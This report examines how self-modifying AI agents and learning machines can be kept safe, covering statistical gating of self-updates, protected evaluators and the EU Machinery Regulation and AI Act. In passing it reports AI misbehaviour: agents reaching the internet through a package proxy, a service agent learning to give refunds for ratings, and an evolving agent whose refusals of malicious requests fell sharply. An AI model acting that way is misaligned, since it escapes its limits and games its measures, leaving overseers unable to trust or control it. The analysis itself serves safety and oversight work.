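All these names refer to a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than continuing unchanged, which includes continuing to search for better proofs. According to *Goedel Machines*, it could change its own goal if the new goal was provably better by the standard of the old one.

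Such a proof would be a much stronger safeguard than a benchmark, but nobody knows how to obtain one for a complex learning system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might have been designed for a different setup and confuse the agent. The outcome depends on how the language model reacts, which no practical set of axioms describes.

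*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes the current and proposed versions, runs both on newly drawn tasks, and adopts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. A lifetime error budget, like the one for medical updates, limits the chance of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge Feng, Emerson and Simon's earlier work on medical software as a main precedent.

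They illustrate the need for such a test with a simple program that calculates areas under curves. The program could change one setting over 40 rounds, and in 2,000 simulated runs the researchers knew which changes were improvements. When the program adopted every change that did better on a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. That count includes harmless changes that had no effect. In a demonstration with an image classifier, the full method accepted one update and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions are too few to confirm an error rate.

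The price is a large number of test tasks. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is always sufficient:

n = (2 ÷ μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true improvement, α is the error allowed for this test and β is the accepted chance of missing a real improvement. Suppose β is 20%, the lifetime error limit is 5%, and the k-th test is allowed an error of 5% ÷ (k × (k + 1)). For a 10-point improvement, the first test needs about 2,000 tasks and the 80th about 4,400. For a 2-point improvement, they need about 51,000 and 110,000. Other kinds of test may need fewer, but small improvements always take many tasks to confirm.

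The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot touch the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer. A system that rewrites its own evaluator, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, would therefore fall outside the guarantee unless somebody justified each change separately. Wu and colleagues also describe two later frameworks from 2026, SEA and Safe Harness. SEA places similar tests inside a broader agent design, whose overall safety remains unproved.

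An even more serious limitation is that the test protects only the score it measures. SE-Agent solved 23 of 50 programming problems (46%) before it built up its memory and 30 (60%) afterwards. If it still solved the original 23, the chance of gaining seven without a real improvement is at most (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. On fresh problems, that result would pass the first test in the scheme above, and the gate would have let through a memory that cut the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. A safe gate needs a separate test for every property the maker wants to keep.

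### What a tolerance could cover

Researchers have measured several quantities that could appear in a tolerance, but only over short periods:

| Agent | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Safe responses to harmful requests | 200 training steps |
| SE-Agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 3 rounds |
| Customer service agent | Unsafe responses to 10 test questions | 100 rounds |
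| AFlow | Refusals to write malicious code | 20 revisions |
| Agents in Zhao and colleagues' study | Harmful tasks carried out | Up to 800 steps |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming tasks solved | 80 new versions |

In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) defines a cycle as one pass through choosing goals, acting, judging the results and updating the agent. A cycle is a long round of training in some systems and a single small adjustment in others, so cycles are not directly comparable across systems. A tolerance must therefore specify which changes count and how many the agent may make between tests.

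For a coding agent, a tolerance might read as follows, with invented figures.

*After each update to its memory, tools or workflow, the agent carries out at most 1 in 100 malicious requests of the listed kinds and refuses at most 2 in 100 legitimate ones. The maker claims each limit with 95% confidence.*

This claim can be checked, but the usual test sets are too small. Even if an agent refused all 160 malicious requests in the set used for SE-Agent, that would show only that its failure rate on similar requests was below about 1.9%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 requests without a failure, the same number of trials as for the robot fleet. If an agent saves a memory after every task, its maker would have to repeat the test each time, so in practice the maker would test changes in batches.

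The phrase "of the listed kinds" is the weakest part. The warehouse arm's operating envelope was a list of package sizes and a stationary belt, but people use a general-purpose agent for whatever occurs to them, and attackers look for requests that no benchmark contains. Jiang notes that developers design and test each method of self-improvement within one kind of task, so its performance on other kinds is mostly a prediction. Jiang also keeps evaluation tasks outside the agent's control, because an agent that chose its own could raise its score by picking easier ones.

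Many safety benchmarks also use another language model to judge the answers. Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on the 40 cases with misleading records and found at most two disagreements for any model. That agreement is good enough for estimating an average, but not for checking a limit of 1 in 100, which is smaller than the judge's possible error.

A maker can rely less on benchmarks by limiting what the agent can do, as the safety monitor did for the taxiing aircraft. Shao and colleagues recommend running all agent-written code in a sandbox, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, recording every self-modification and keeping tested versions to restore. Fixed limits on files, spending and network access still apply after the agent changes, provided it cannot get around them. Chen and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a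 company that hosts AI models, in which agents used a proxy meant for downloading software packages to reach the internet. An evolving agent would have the same route available, although self-evolution did not cause that incident.

Returning to an earlier version is also difficult. If an agent saves a bad lesson, builds it into a tool and shares the tool with other agents, deleting the original memory leaves the tool and its copies in place. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such derived tools and copies, or on whether the problem returns when the agent starts evolving again.

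## The EU Machinery Regulation on self-evolving behaviour

Most agents that rewrite themselves handle only text and code. When such a system controls a machine with moving parts, European product-safety law applies to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. (The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, gives 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 made the Regulation's dates six days later, as IBF Solutions, a compliance software company, explains.)

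The Regulation would cover a package-sorting arm like Robin in a European warehouse. Aircraft and road vehicles such as Waymo's cars have their own rules. The Regulation lets machines keep learning after sale, whereas EASA's proposal for aviation would prevent this in safety-related systems.

### When an independent body has to assess the machine

Makers of most machines may check for themselves that a machine meets the Regulation. For the six categories in Part A of Annex I, they need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Four of the categories are conventional equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that ensures a safety function, which is a function that protects people from a risk. Point 5 covers safety components sold separately, while point 6 covers systems that a maker builds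 into its own machine, in which case the notified body assesses only the system.

Suppose a mobile robot carries shelves around a warehouse and learns faster routes from its own trips. A laser scanner with fixed logic stops it whenever someone comes too close. The learning affects only the routes, so neither point applies. If the maker replaced the scanner with a camera network that kept learning to recognise people, point 6 would apply. This gives makers a good reason to keep learning out of safety functions, as the designers of the taxiing aircraft's monitor did.

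A presentation by VDMA, the German engineering industry association, lists three ways for a notified body to carry out the assessment: examining a specimen of the product, verifying each unit, or approving and supervising the maker's quality system. Examining a specimen shows what the product was like on one date. Approving the quality system seems more useful for a product that keeps changing, because it can cover how the maker tests each change.

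A category belongs in Part A of the list if it presents a serious risk and meets one of several other conditions, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. The Commission can move a category to Part B, which has lighter rules, once those conditions no longer hold.

### The rules for a robot that learns its routes

Annex III sets the safety requirements for the machine as a whole. Several apply to any autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour, even if the learning has nothing to do with a safety function, so they cover the robot with the laser scanner.

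Before selling the robot, the maker has to assess the hazards it can foresee from the robot's "intended evolution" over its life. If the robot learns faster routes, the maker should expect it to find the shortcut behind the packing stations, where people step backwards without looking. The duty covers only what the maker can foresee at the time of sale. Few people would have foreseen that a customer service agent would learn to hand out refunds to get high ratings, and a robot could also learn something its maker didn't expect.

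Section 1.2.1 of the annex requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. One such change would be shrinking the scanner's stopping zone, which the robot might learn to do because halts slow its work.

A change outside the safety function can break the rule too. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s it needs 1.6 m to stop, so a stopping zone of 2 m is long enough. If the robot learns to drive at 3 m/s, it needs 3.15 m, and the unchanged zone is more than a metre too short. The maker therefore has to cap the speed or lengthen the zone as the speed rises.

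The control system must also keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. The maker could draw a map of permitted aisles and reject any learned route that leaves them. This is easy to check, but a map covers much less than an operating envelope. A route can stay inside the permitted aisles and still cross a wet floor where the robot needs twice the distance to stop.

The Regulation requires that staff be able to correct the machine at all times so that it stays inherently safe, but sets no time limit for a correction. The maker could store the last approved set of routes and let staff restore it with one command. If the robots share what they learn, staff would also have to correct the rest of the fleet. The same difficulty arises when software agents copy each other's tools.

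Where relevant, the robot must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. For example, a robot that learned a new route overnight might project its next turn onto the floor to help people working nearby.

Finally, the regulation sets two periods for keeping records. The robot's software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that these data are kept for one year. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must be available for five years after each upload. For example, if the maker uploads a version on 1 March 2027 and the robot halts for a worker on 1 June, the log entry for that version must be kept until 1 March 2032 and the data about the halt until 1 June 2028. Both records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements.

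The one-year period is short for a machine that changes slowly. If a learned person detector gets worse over three years, the data from when it worked well may be gone by the time anyone investigates. It is also unclear whether the five-year log must include changes the robot learned by itself, since nobody uploaded them. A separate clause requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration, but sets no retention period.

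These requirements are mandatory, but if current technology does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the annex requires the maker to come as close as possible.

### Changes that the manufacturer foresaw

If someone makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

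- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the warehouse's owner installs another company's software that raises the robot's top speed to 3 m/s, and the robot then needs another scanner and changes to its safety controls, the modification is substantial. The same increase would not be substantial if the robot's maker had planned for it from the start. Excluding planned changes is reasonable because the maker's risk assessment must cover the hazards of the robot's intended evolution. However, unlike a US change control plan for medical software, the definition doesn't require the maker to state in advance how well the changed machine must perform.

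The condition about guards and strength suits learned systems poorly. If a retrained person detector misses more people, the usual remedy is better training rather than a new guard or a stronger frame. The retraining may therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though it has increased the risk. The maker could still have broken the rule against changes that lead to hazardous situations.

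The definition also leaves open who is responsible if the robot makes an unforeseen change by itself. The experts drafting the Commission's guide to the Regulation have discussed substantial modification, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described "slow progress" after two meetings.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

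The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components in machines are frozen before sale, so the number that need outside assessment depends largely on whether the term covers frozen components.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models count as self-evolving. In its view, the Regulation covers what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. A trained network responds to patterns that its makers never specified, so it is unpredictable whether or not it is still learning. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and standards, says that designers of neural networks often cannot explain, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did. A maker that relied on such a network to protect people from moving parts would therefore struggle to assess the risk, even if the network were frozen.

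*Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), by TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, takes the opposite view. It concludes that the rules on self-evolving behaviour do not cover fully trained systems, which it considers especially important in practice. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), slides from the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, agrees and cites Recital 55 of the Regulation, though recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own.

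Each testing organisation has an interest in its reading. Intertek sells AI assessments, and TÜV AI.Lab used the narrow reading to argue that machines also needed the stricter requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

The wording favours the narrow reading. Annex III refers to hazards that arise during the machine's life as it evolves, and to a learning phase of the machine itself. A network that learned only in its manufacturer's data centre does not evolve in this sense. If training before sale were enough, a conventional controller that engineers had tuned by automatic trial and error might also count as self-evolving.

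The best argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves the two categories almost empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in use, especially when section 1.2.1 forbids any change that could create a hazard. It would be odd to require outside assessment for products that hardly anyone makes while exempting those that many companies sell.

The consequences depend on how the maker sells the component. Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect people, whether or not they use AI. Their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission recognises as a way of meeting the law. But Part B covers these devices only as separate products, because the Regulation defines a safety component as something sold independently. For a person detector, the readings therefore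 lead to these results:

| Person detector | Sold separately | Built in by the robot's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, broad reading | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, narrow reading | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements | The maker may assess it alone |

The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that robot makers build themselves. A company that sells frozen detectors separately will probably need a notified body however the dispute is resolved, until suitable AI standards exist.

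### The Commission's guide

The European Commission's guide could settle the question in practice but has not yet done so. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that only four chapters have been published, covering seat belts and other restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection against tampering. The tampering chapter explains parts of section 1.2.1, including the five-year log, but the article does not list the rule on changes during learning among the chapter's topics.

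A separate group is writing about AI in safety functions. In April 2026 its leader had to draft a "base" proposal because the experts held a "wide variety of positions", according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group. In October the editorial group had still not fully approved the draft. The Commission plans to publish the complete guide by the end of 2026 but has not announced a date, so manufacturers may have very little time to read it before the Regulation applies.

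Even a clear answer in the guide would not be binding. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials confirmed that the guide is purely supportive. In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states pointed out that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. The same would apply to a dispute over a frozen model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

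The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many safety components of machines. Under the original plan, a maker would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements directly, as well as those of the Machinery Regulation.

The engineering industry objected to this overlap. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of VDMA called for an end to "burdensome double regulation" and said that the AI Act was delaying the adoption of AI in industry. ZVEI (2025), the German electrical and digital industry association, noted that the two laws define "safety component" differently, so the same product with the same risks can be a safety component under one law but not the other. For example, a detector built into a robot can be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

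The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) pointed out that the law already let makers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management, so they would not need two separate systems.

TÜV AI.Lab opposed the European Parliament's proposal to remove whole sectors from the AI Act's direct requirements. It examined the product laws of 12 sectors and found AI-specific requirements only in the machinery law, where they covered only part of the subject. It predicted that replacements for the AI Act's rules would take 5 to 10 years at best and might never come.

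The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the legislators' compromise. It moved only machinery to the AI Act's list of sectors that follow their own laws, and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These rules must give protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

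The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products start on the same date, so there will be no gap for machinery if the Commission is on time. This answers much of TÜV AI.Lab's objection. But if the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply directly in the meantime. The EU has also postponed those requirements once already because the standards were not ready.

The dispute over frozen models could also create a gap. The AI Act's definition of high-risk does not depend on whether a system keeps learning, and the Commission's draft guidelines list drift among the failures that can make an AI system a safety component. However, a system is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment of the product. The draft treats the categories in both parts of Annex I as meeting this condition. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector that a robot maker builds in-house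 appears to belong to neither part. It could then be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements, although the general rules on control systems would still apply.

### Learning after sale under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates continued learning more explicitly than the Machinery Regulation does. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. The warehouse robot could create such a loop by avoiding an aisle after an obstruction slowed a few trips. It would then collect no more data from that aisle and never learn that the obstruction had gone. The loop could become dangerous if the robot sent all its traffic past the packing stations instead.

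Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning after sale, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the maker specified the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation, whose definition requires only that the maker foresaw or planned the change. After an accident, a maker could more easily claim to have foreseen a change than to have documented it.

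The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so the duty to control feedback loops should apply to machinery. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 43, so the looser definition of a foreseen change will continue to apply to machines unless the Commission goes beyond the list.

The list does include the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These may matter most for a machine that changes, because they require its maker to keep collecting evidence about how the machine performs in use.

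### Looking for a number

The robot's maker could follow all the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour without stating a failure rate. The ban on changes that "could lead to hazardous situations" gives no probability or confidence level. Taken literally, it might forbid all learning, because almost any change in a moving machine could lead to a hazard in some circumstances. In practice, the maker and any notified body have to decide how unlikely a hazard must be.

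The Commission has to carry over rules from the AI Act that would bring machinery closer to having a stated tolerance. Article 9 of the Act requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Machine makers would then have to publish an accuracy figure, but the law would not set a minimum.

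Technical standards could provide one. ISO 13849-1, widely used for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to one in a million hours. If 100 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, a function at the weaker end of level d would fail dangerously about once every two years across the fleet. Showing by testing alone that a function meets that weaker limit would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or six years for the whole fleet, and the detector could not change during that time.

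These figures mainly concern hardware faults, such as a broken circuit, and the standard covers software through rules for developing it. A camera network can miss a person even when every part works as designed. If a robot meets 20 people an hour and its network misses one in 10,000, it misses someone every 500 hours on average. That is 2,000 times as often as the weaker end of level d allows, though most misses would not cause an accident. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses such problems but sets no requirements.

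The Commission is also reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the Regulation. According to the minutes of its expert group's April meeting, it will add restrictions where a standard does not fully cover new requirements, including those on AI safety. A maker that follows such a standard would still have to show separately that its AI is safe. A new standard, EN 50742, covers protection against tampering. It could help keep a learning machine's software and records intact, but it is not meant to limit how often a learned detector may fail.

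Until machinery has its own AI standards, the Omnibus lets makers rely on those written for the AI Act, but only for the requirements those standards cover and only after the Commission has formally recognised them.
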